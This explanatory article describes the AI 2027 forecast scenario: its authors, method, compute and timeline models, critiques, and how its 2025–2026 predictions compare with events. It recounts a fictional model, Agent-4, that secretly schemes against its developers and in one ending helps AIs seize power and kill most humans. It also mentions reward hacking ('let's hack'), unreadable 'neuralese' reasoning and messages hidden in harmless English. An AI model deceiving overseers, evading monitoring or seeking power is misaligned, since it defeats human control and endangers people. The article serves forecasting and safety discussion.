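# AI 2027: the scenario of superintelligence in 2027 and its race and slowdown endings

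## Who wrote AI 2027, how, and what it was meant to show

*AI 2027* is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on a website of the same name on 3 April 2025. The companies in it are fictional, but the authors presented its events as their best guess at how AI could automate AI research and, within about a year of that, reach superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

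The story begins in mid-2025, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. The leading American company, which AI 2027 calls OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, builds its models mainly to speed up its own research. Early in 2027 China steals a copy of its model Agent-2, which keeps DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese company, close behind. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, writes software better and faster than any human engineer, and Agent-4 then overtakes the human researchers too. But Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend, and it secretly works against them. Safety researchers find signs of this, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and in October 2027 a committee of company leaders and government officials has to choose between carrying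 on and slowing down. In the race ending, the committee carries on, Agent-4 builds a successor that shares its own goals, AIs effectively come to run the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, switches to a safer way of building its models, and ends up with a superintelligence that has the intended goals and is controlled by the same small committee.

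### The authors

Kokotajlo, the lead author, joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked there on scenario planning. When he left, he called on the top AI companies to be more transparent, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, describes Kokotajlo's departure as a dramatic split in mid-2024 and traces the project back to it. In 2021 Kokotajlo had published a forecast that ran to 2026 and promised a sequel, but he could not speculate freely in public as an employee, and the sequel had not appeared by the time he left. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, to write it.

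Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen did AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard and knew about chips. These three and Kokotajlo wrote the content. Alexander, a well-known blogger, volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style and takes no credit for the forecast.

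Lifland gave a fuller account of the work in August 2026, in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He wrote most of the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative. Dean, working part-time, handled computing power and security, while Lifland moved on to forecasting dates. Alexander spent the least time on it of the five, but Lifland thinks he probably contributed a great deal to its success. The story's vividness is therefore no evidence for the forecast, since it came from someone who did not make the forecast.

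### The forecast of 2021

The authors offer as evidence Kokotajlo's earlier attempt, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn. By the authors' own account, he foresaw models that reason in writing before they answer, the use of more computing power on each answer, sweeping American controls on AI chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million.

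In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo explained that he made his predictions by repeatedly looking for the obvious next step. Once a model predicted text well, he reasoned, companies would retrain it to produce useful text, which would make it a chatbot. The chatbot could then write notes to itself and search the web to reach a better answer. Next would come several copies that call on one another and review one another's work, which he called "bureaucracies" and developers now call agent frameworks. He admits to some luck with the exact years.

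Kokotajlo also got a good deal wrong. He expected the export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, and it got worse. He thought agents would come from training on games such as Diplomacy, a negotiation board game, whereas companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. His largest error was predicting that a wave of AI propaganda would split the internet into political camps, each with its own technology. He mostly concedes this error, though he adds that nobody outside the bot farms can measure the propaganda's effect well.

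*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) goes through the 2021 forecast's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marks 19 of 35 as totally correct, 9 as partly correct or ambiguous and 7 as wrong. Five of the seven errors fall in 2024, the last year graded. These are one reader's verdicts on loosely worded claims, but the record is strong for a text of that date, and it is fair to give the authors some credit for it. It is less clear how much of that credit carries over to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo himself cautions that the newer story covers fewer years but more technological upheaval, including an "intelligence explosion" in which AI research speeds itself up, and that nothing in the 2021 forecast tested his judgement on that.

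### How they wrote it

The method was much the same as in 2021. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say in the PDF edition of *AI 2027* that they repeatedly asked themselves "what would happen next". They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, and did this many times.

In the Asterisk interview, Kokotajlo defends writing scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting, where people assign probabilities to narrowly defined events. Writing a possibility out in full can expose plot holes that nobody can fix, or show that each step towards a seemingly crazy outcome makes sense. It also raises questions that forecasters would not have thought to ask. But a full story is far less likely to come true than any single claim in it, because every added detail is another chance to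 be wrong.

The authors also drew on tabletop exercises, four-hour sessions in which 8 to 14 people act out the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches top human experts at practically all mental work). Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most sessions end in superintelligence. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. All of them start in April 2027 of the scenario, when a superhuman coder already exists and China has its weights. The exercises can therefore suggest how people might behave in that position, but they aren't evidence about whether the world will reach it.

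Outside readers commented on the drafts. On the site's main page, the AI Futures Project reports about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people; elsewhere it reports more than a dozen exercises and hundreds of reviewers. It thanks, among others, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who publicly recommended the scenario, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI methods. Those who commented did not necessarily agree with the scenario.

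Five research supplements accompany the story:

- The compute forecast projects how much computing power AI companies will have and what they will use it for.
- The timelines forecast estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task of that company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply.
- The takeoff forecast estimates how long it takes to get from there to superintelligence.
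- The AI goals forecast lays out competing hypotheses about which goals advanced AIs will end up with.
- The security forecast assesses how well the leading company can protect its models and research secrets from thieves, foreign states among them.

Alexander complains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers missed these documents, which in his view turn a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research. Lifland describes a smaller role for them on AXRP. The compute figures came early and went straight into the scenario. The goals forecast began as a list of hypotheses, and the authors chose the one they thought most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff work had some influence on the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise these two forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning.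 The year in the title was therefore close to Kokotajlo's own estimate when the writing began, rather than the output of a model.

### What it was for

The authors say on the site that their goal is predictive accuracy and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they deny trying to bring the events about by predicting them and say they hope none of it happens. Critics have charged that the story nonetheless contributes to the race it describes. The authors argued that claims about the future of AI are often too vague to check, and that hardly anyone had tried to describe a plausible path through superintelligence from start to finish. The project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, $100 for finding any error, and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on something that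 would have altered the story substantially.

In 2026, Lifland described an aim that the site states less plainly, which was to reach people whom an abstract argument does not and make the subject feel more real and pressing to them. This aim conflicts a little with predictive accuracy, because the details that make a scene feel real are the least likely to come true. He says that he and his coauthors tried to be as plausible as possible at the chosen level of detail. On large questions, such as whether the AIs are misaligned or how far the government gets involved, they tried to write what they thought most likely, and on small ones they filled in something. He gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would have the particular goals they have in the story.

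They also could not simply write down the most likely event for each month. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every time, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A story written this way will therefore tend to have too few drastic events, and Lifland suspects that AI 2027 still does.

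The authors wrote the race ending first, as the outcome that seemed most plausible to them. They then added the slowdown ending, which branches from the same point, to show how humans might stay in control. Lifland says they also worried that a single ending would make them look surer of disaster than they were. For a while they tried to write a good outcome in which the world takes as long as it needs to make AI safe. They gave up because they could not make the international politics believable, and settled for a version in which a pause of a few months happens to be enough. Lifland agrees that humanity is luckier in this ending than it should expect to be. The authors think slowing down is the better choice at the branching point, but they do not endorse many of the other decisions in either ending.

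### Why 2027, if the authors expected it later

Much of the confusion about the scenario comes from mixing up the modal year of a forecast with its median year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. Her modal year, the most likely one, is 2027. Her median year, the first by which the event is at least as likely as not to have happened, is 2029, because the total probability is 40% by the end of 2028 and 52% by the end of 2029. She can call 2027 the most likely year while giving the event only a 25% chance of happening by the end of it.

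The year 2027 was roughly the mode of the team's forecasts, meaning the single most likely year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median forecasts for AGI when the scenario was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, who expected the superhuman coder in 2030. Alexander gave only a range for the rest of the team, including himself, of later in the 2020s or the early 2030s. He advised readers to treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, faster than about four in five of the futures the team had in mind.

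Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028. The scenario was published two months later, and the authors kept the old date partly because changing it would have been so much work. That is understandable, but most people meet a forecast through its title, and this one named a year by which none of the five authors thought AGI more likely than not. On 22 November 2025 they added a note to the site "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Two months after adding the note, the AI Futures Project was still correcting newspapers that had compared the old mode with a new median, and it acknowledged that it had not displayed the old medians very prominently. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*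 (2026) put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The project's expected dates moved later, then slightly earlier in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The pace of events within 2027 is a separate uncertainty. In Appendix C of the PDF edition, the authors warn that their forecast is much better supported through the end of 2026 than after it. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario and the effects compound, so those trends become a poor guide. Over that year the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The authors call this pace roughly their median guess and think it could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower, so the same progress could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. By October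 2027 in the scenario, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

### How a model gets its behaviour

The plot depends on the fact that developers train current AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. A model is a very large artificial neural network, and what it can do depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training begins with random weights. The developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, have it predict each next word, and adjust the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. After "Pleased to meet", for example, it should predict "you". Once a network does this well across much of the internet, its weights encode a great deal of knowledge. The weights are stored in a file,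 and anyone who copies it has the model, which is why a theft can matter so much in the story.

In a second stage, the developers train the network to follow instructions and to complete tasks by trial and error, adjusting it towards whatever scored well. They also try to give it a character. OpenBrain has a document for this, the Spec, which combines broad aims such as "assist the user" with a long list of specific rules. (OpenAI has a real document of this kind, as does Anthropic, which calls its own a constitution.) A model is aligned if it really has the goals and principles its developers intended, and misaligned otherwise.

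Nobody can yet read a model's weights to find out why it behaves honestly. A model that has given honest answers in every test may be committed to honesty, may be honest because that has been rewarded so far, or may be honest only about things the testers can check. All three produce the same test results. Training doesn't separate them either, because if a grader cannot distinguish a true claim from one that merely looks true, training rewards both equally. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity, is not yet good enough to show which explanation is right. This is why AI 2027 repeatedly says that OpenBrain's models will "hopefully" turn out helpful, harmless and honest.

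Developers can partly see how a model thinks by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out in ordinary language before it answers. AI 2027 cites a case in which OpenAI researchers caught models cheating on their grading partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. In the scenario, developers lose this ability in March 2027, when OpenBrain lets Agent-3 reason in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that humans cannot read. AI 2027 concedes that this may not happen. It says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story becomes more hopeful.

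## From unreliable assistants to automated AI research

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses each of its models to develop the next one faster. The process starts slowly, with the unreliable agents of mid-2025. Companies advertise them as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people use them. Specialised coding agents do better. They take instructions over a workplace chat program and make large changes to software on their own, sometimes saving a programmer days of work.

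By the end of 2025, OpenBrain's latest public model is Agent-0, trained with 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. That is 50 times AI 2027's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenBrain is also building datacentres that could complete a 10²⁸ FLOP training run in about 150 days. AI 2027 describes this as a thousand times GPT-4's training compute, though by its own figures it is 500 times.

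OpenBrain makes its next model, Agent-1, especially good at helping with AI research, because automating more of its research could help it pull ahead of its American and Chinese rivals. Coding is also a convenient skill to train, because a computer can automatically check whether a program works and OpenBrain has a lot of its own code to train on. Agent-1 solves well-specified problems very quickly. But it does badly at even simple tasks that take a long time, such as finishing a video game it has not played before, so people have to split their work into smaller pieces for it.

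Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments. Each of OpenBrain's researchers now manages a team of AIs. Agent-3 follows in March, a month after the theft of Agent-2. By June most of the human staff have nothing useful to add. The best of them still help decide what to investigate, but when they propose an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. In September Agent-4 overtakes even these researchers at judging what to investigate.

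| Date | Model | What it can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-0 | Carries out short tasks, unreliably | None given |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems under close management | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Latest version of Agent-1 | Does the same kind of work better | 2x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best research engineers, but chooses experiments like a below-average OpenBrain scientist | 3x |
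| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does any coding task better, faster and more cheaply than the best human | 4x |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research with some human guidance | 10x |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 on the way | Dominates AI research | 25x |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50x |

### What the multiplier measures

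A progress multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. "Algorithms" covers every method of getting more capable models out of the same computing power, including whole new approaches to AI, but not extra chips or bigger datacentres. The multiplier applies to the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

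In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the imaginary company without AI help the staff and computing power that OpenBrain would have had if past trends had continued. The company may use AIs to generate training data or as the subjects of experiments, but it may not use any AI from after 2024 to speed up its work on algorithms. No such company exists for comparison, so every multiplier in the story is an estimate.

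A multiplier of 4 makes AI as a whole advance about 2.5 times faster, because AI help speeds up only the progress that comes from better algorithms. AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms supply about half of normal progress and greater computing power the other half. If normal progress is 1 unit a year, a 4x multiplier raises the half from algorithms to 2 units and leaves the half from computing power unchanged, for a total of 2.5 units. AI 2027 instead halves the multiplier and gives "roughly 2x". For June 2027, the full calculation gives 5.5x, while AI 2027 gives about 5x. Halving works well for large multipliers, but it would turn the 1.5x of early 2026 into 0.75x, a slowdown, when the full calculation gives 1.25x.

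The multiplier is also relative to the pace of human research, so a high one does not guarantee much progress. AI 2027 gives an example with a multiplier of 100. Suppose that under ordinary human research, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year. With the multiplier, it would halve every 3.65 days. But there may be only five to ten halvings left before researchers run out of improvements, which would bring the cost down to between a thirty-second and a thousandth of its starting level. Humans alone would reach that limit in five to ten years, while the AIs would reach it in 18 to 37 days and get no further. Agent-4 is close to such a limit in September 2027, when it is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week and will soon exhaust what its own basic design allows. Further progress in the story therefore depends on new designs as well as faster work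 on the old ones.

### How OpenBrain builds Agent-3

The first change comes with Agent-2, which OpenBrain never really stops training. Developers normally train a model, stop, and release it, with occasional updates. Copies of Agent-2 produce large amounts of artificial training data, OpenBrain keeps the best of it, and the model trains on that. OpenBrain updates the weights every day, and the new version generates the next day's data. The model also practises on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks, and OpenBrain pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. The PDF edition of *AI 2027* puts the cost of these recordings at about $4 billion a year, for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. By March, three huge datacentres of Agent-2 copies are generating data and two more are updating the weights.

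Agent-2's research then yields two breakthroughs, which are combined in Agent-3. One is neuralese. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer passes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, up to the next. After the top layer, the model produces a token, which is a word or part of a word, and then starts again from the bottom to produce the next one. Each pass can look back at intermediate results from earlier passes, but only the token travels from the top of the stack back to the bottom. If a line of reasoning needs more successive steps than there are layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it again. AI 2027 compares this to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep taking notes.

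A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000), roughly the size of one number in the model's internal vector. Neuralese recurrence feeds the whole vector back to the model's early layers, and AI 2027 estimates that this could carry over 1,000 times more information. Agent-3's long-term memory also consists of vectors, and all the agents in a company can share some of them.

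The drawback of neuralese is slower training. When an ordinary model trains on a sentence, it can practise predicting every word at the same time, because the earlier words are already known. With neuralese, each step also needs a vector produced by the step before, so the model must go through the sentence one word at a time and the chips do less work per second. Researchers at Meta published a version of the idea in 2024, but AI 2027 knows of no leading company that had put it into its best models by April 2025, and guesses that this inefficiency was the reason. It expects the benefits to outweigh the slower training by April 2027, as techniques improve and more of the training happens after the stage of predicting internet text. If they do not, it suggests that models could still end up thinking in an efficient artificial language, or passing messages to one another inside English that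 looks harmless.

The other breakthrough is a better form of iterated distillation and amplification, a way of turning slow, expensive thinking into fast, cheap thinking. It has two steps:

1. Amplification: take a model and spend far more computing power on each problem. Let it think for longer, give it tools, run many copies and keep only the best answers.
2. Distillation: train a new model to reach those same answers quickly and cheaply. Then go back to the first step with the new model.

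Suppose a model solves a coding problem in one attempt out of ten. If it makes 30 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Training on the successful attempts makes the model more likely to succeed on its first try, and the developers can move on to harder problems. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, learned in much the same way. It searched through many possible moves to find a good one, then trained itself to pick such moves with less searching.

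The method depends on being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. That is easy in Go, and fairly easy in mathematics and coding, where developers had used early versions of the method for years. In the scenario, models have now become good enough at judging work with no clear right answer, such as the quality of a report, that developers can use the method for many more tasks. AI 2027 offers little argument for this important claim. If the judging model makes mistakes, distillation will train the next model to exploit them.

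### Why a superhuman coder only quadruples the pace

In March 2027 OpenBrain uses about 6% of its computing power to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3. AI 2027 equates this workforce to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster than normal, which implies four copies per coder. (A footnote in the PDF edition gives roughly eight copies per coder, which would make only 25,000 coders.) The workforce does as much coding as 1.5 million of the world's best programmers, yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times faster.

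Coding is one stage of a research cycle in which researchers think of an experiment, write the code, wait for the experiment to run, discuss the result and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but barely speeds up the other stages. If coding had taken up half of the cycle and the other stages took as long as before, even instantaneous coding would only double the pace of research.

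They get a higher number because very fast coding lets a company organise the other stages differently. The largest gain comes from how it allocates its chips. A team that normally has 20% of the company's chips would work only about 1.5 times faster if it had all of them, since most would sit idle while the team wrote code. With almost no wait for code, it could work about five times faster, so it makes sense to give the most valuable project all the chips for a while. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this would make research as a whole 1.5 to 3 times faster. They add a factor of 1.2 to 2 for designing smaller experiments, another 1.2 to 2 for catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, and 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments. They then reduce the total slightly because copies of the same model will share the same blind spots.

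Multiplying these ranges gives 5.8, with a 90% chance that the value is between 3.4 and 10 if the assumptions are right. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded this down to 5 for their forecast, and the story uses 4. They say the number is a guess, but it is a fairly modest one for a company that no longer needs human programmers.

### What a researcher has that a coder lacks

Agent-3 can carry out any experiment but isn't especially good at choosing which to run. AI 2027 uses the term "research taste" for the skill of deciding what to study next, picking the experiments that will teach the most, and drawing the right conclusions from them. Agent-2's research taste is at about the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. It is harder to train than coding because it can take months to find out whether a choice was good, and there are few examples to train on. Once Agent-3 has automated coding, OpenBrain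 uses it to build exercises that train research taste. In one, a thousand copies share a few hundred chips, work together on research problems, and score higher for more impressive results.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher. They give a 25% chance that it will need only new training exercises, a 30% chance that it will need exercises that take much more computing power, and a 30% chance that there will be a real scientific obstacle, such as current methods needing too much data. If a gap remains, they estimate that human researchers would need about four years to close it. But the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 over this period, so the typical wait in their simulation is only about four months.

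Their estimate of 25 is uncertain. The method that had given 5.8 for the coder gave 417 for the researcher, which they thought too high, so they tried two others. In one, they imagined that every researcher at the company works 30 times faster, which leaves each with only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thinking. Using two informal polls of AI researchers, they guessed that this shortage would cut the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 3, because they all need the same chips. Making everyone as good as the company's best researcher multiplies it by 2.5, but the copies are so alike that this about halves the total. The result is 26. The other method started from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies and gave 24.

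The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but both include the same factor of 2.5, which comes from eight of the authors' friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The authors asked them how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than average. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which 3.25 came from research taste alone. Without the factor of 2.5, a superhuman researcher would speed up algorithmic progress by about 10 times.

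In the scenario, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits even Agent-4. By September, 300,000 copies are running at about 50 times human speed, so each does a year of thinking every week, and each is better at AI research than any human. Yet algorithmic progress is only 50 times faster, no more than their thinking speed alone might suggest. Agent-4 also learns much more quickly than earlier models, but it still needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to acquire the same skills. AI 2027 estimates that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, so Agent-4 needs about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to reach human level, as much as Agent-1's entire training run.

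The scenario's last two steps are an AI vastly better than the best human researcher, in November 2027, and superintelligence, in December. The takeoff forecast gives the first a multiplier of 250. The estimates behind both steps are extremely uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland think human researchers alone would need 19 years for the first step and 95 years for the second, with an 80% range for the second of 2.4 years to a million. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the scenario.

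### Whether experiments would hold the AIs back

The most serious objection to this ladder is that AI research depends on experiments and on information from the outside world, which don't arrive faster when researchers think faster. An AI company has only so many chips, large training runs take weeks, and some data has to come from people. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast summarises a version of this argument that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made for the research group Epoch AI. Their argument depends on how much better AI researchers become each time the total effort put into improving them doubles. If their ability more than doubles, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. If it less than doubles, the process slows down and dies out. Erdil and Barnett think that, given the need for experiments and data, ability would roughly double at best, and would soon less than double.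 AI software would then become less than ten times more efficient before the acceleration ended.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect ability to double about four times for each doubling of effort. They reply that a bottleneck limits how many experiments a company can run, but not how much it learns from each one. If an AI chose experiments that were each ten times as informative, research would go ten times faster on the same chips. This is a good answer in principle, and it shows why one slow task need not limit the whole process. But it depends mostly on research taste, and nobody has any data on how far taste can improve beyond the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland point to the large differences between human researchers and the very high pay of the best ones, and infer that there is plenty of room for improvement beyond the human level. Tom Davidson, whose model of diminishing returns they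 adapted, is more cautious. He estimated two doublings in 2022 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2.

The objection matters less for the early steps. The fourfold speed-up from fully automating coding already accounts for slow experiments and needs no superhuman taste. The jump from 25x to 250x comes entirely from taste. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the supplements, expected the superhuman coder to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Its forecasters also expected longer, though still very short, gaps afterwards, with a median of about half a year from coder to researcher and another year to the next milestone, compared with about four months each in the authors' simulation.

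### The critique of the timeline model

Critics also dispute the date of the first big step, March 2027. AI 2027 based this date partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that the length of coding tasks AIs could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human, had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. If the doublings keep getting faster, AIs could complete tasks that take a human years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027.

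titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, took apart the model and the computer code behind AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. titotal, a computational physicist who posts under that name, objected most to a curve to which the forecasters gave roughly a 40% chance. Its first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years wherever it starts, even from a nanosecond. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well, and by 2030 one had gone to infinity while the other had reached tasks of a few months. A widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model at all. And when titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was already 66%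 faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, had put the effect of AI tools on algorithmic progress at 3% to 30%.

Lifland replied in the comments the same day. He accepted several of the points, including the one about the graph, and awarded titotal $500, but he defended modelling things for which there is little data, because leaving them out would also be a guess. A fuller reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, reported that fixing the faults found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median date for the superhuman coder in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. That is a large correction to a forecast published to support a story set in 2027, though Lifland's revised models still gave about a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project has since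 replaced both the timelines and takeoff forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) has the full automation of coding arriving about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the project now expects less of a speed-up from earlier AIs like Agent-1 and Agent-2.

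## How the predictions for 2025 and 2026 compare with events

AI 2027 gives many figures for 2025 and 2026 that anyone can check as the dates pass, most of them in footnotes or in a panel beside the text. The authors were most confident in this part of the story. Large errors here would count heavily against the later predictions, but accuracy would count less in their favor because it would only show that existing trends had continued, and the drastic changes start in 2027.

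### The predictions

Five of the figures are scores on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models:

- OSWorld tests basic computer tasks. *AI 2027* has agents scoring 65% in mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator, and 80% in early 2026. (One footnote puts a skilled but non-expert human at 70%, another at 80%.)
- SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real faults in open-source software, and automated tests decide whether the repair works. The prediction was 85% in mid-2025.
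- Cybench consists of hacking challenges. The prediction for early 2026 was 85%, which would match a top professional team on challenges that take such a team four hours.
- RE-Bench sets well-defined engineering tasks from AI research. The prediction for early 2026 was a score of 1.3, the level of top human experts with eight hours to work.

Other predictions concern computing power and money. At the end of 2025, OpenBrain's network of datacentres draws 2 gigawatts, has cost $100 billion and has the computing power of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. By early 2026, OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion, annual spending on datacentres has doubled to $400 billion, and the progress multiplier is 1.5. *AI 2027* predicts that OpenBrain's revenue for 2026 will be $35 billion.

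In late 2026 OpenBrain also releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-1. This prediction does little more than extend an existing trend. AI 2027 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of capability was already falling about 50-fold a year. At that rate a tenfold fall takes about seven months, a little less than the gap between the two releases in the story.

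The table compares the main predictions with what happened. One entry relies on *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), in which a reader with no link to the authors tracks 53 predictions from the scenario.

| Due | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | 74.5%, rising to 81% by the end of 2025 |
| Mid-2025 and early 2026 | 65%, then 80% on OSWorld; 85% on Cybench; 1.3 on RE-Bench | Benchmark results mostly late as of April 2026, according to *AI 2027 Tracker* |
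| June 2025 | $500 billion valuation for the leading company | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| End of 2025 | $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 GW; $400 billion a year on datacentres | Compute growth mostly on pace |
| Late 2025 | A public model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP | Probably no training run much larger than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |
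| Early 2026 | $1 trillion valuation | $852 billion at OpenAI in March 2026 |
| Early 2026 | 1.5x progress multiplier | Nobody can measure it directly; Kokotajlo estimates 2x for coding alone |
| Whole of 2026 | $35 billion in revenue for OpenBrain | Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly above $65 billion by the end of July |

### Test scores lagged while revenue ran ahead

The clearest miss is the prediction for SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% within a few months, by mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model of mid-2025, scored 74.5%, and no model had reached 85% even by the end of the year.

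Other forecasters made the same mistake. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which respondents expected 88% on this benchmark by the end of 2025, which was 7 points too high. They also predicted about half of what the leading AI companies would earn. A forecaster who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions in December 2024 and found a year later that the benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high and a revenue forecast was much too low.

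AI 2027 also underestimated revenue, though only slightly. OpenAI ended 2025 with about $20 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). Coding agents grew fastest. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025 and over $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. This fits the scenario's claim that specialised coding agents would succeed while general personal assistants struggled.

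Revenue is probably the more informative of the two measures, because the scenario depends on AIs doing useful work, and customers who keep paying are better evidence of that than a test score. But revenue also depends on things other than ability. The AI Futures Project mentions profit margins and the share of its chips that a company uses to serve customers rather than to train models. A company can also earn a great deal from AIs that contribute nothing to AI research.

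Benchmarks have a different weakness, which is that no result, early or late, will settle how much they reveal about real ability. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than people who expected it later. But someone who thinks the tests reveal little about real ability can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is far off. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

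Valuations have consistently risen later than the scenario predicted. OpenAI reached $500 billion about four months after the leading company does in the scenario, and it was still below $1 trillion in March 2026. By late September it was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while the scenario has the leading company at $2.5 trillion or more by the end of the year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judge that growth in computing power kept up with the scenario, with the possible exception of the size of the largest training runs. Their best guess in February 2026 was that no company had carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's from a year earlier. They stress that this is very uncertain because companies reveal so little about their training runs.

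### Turning the results into a pace

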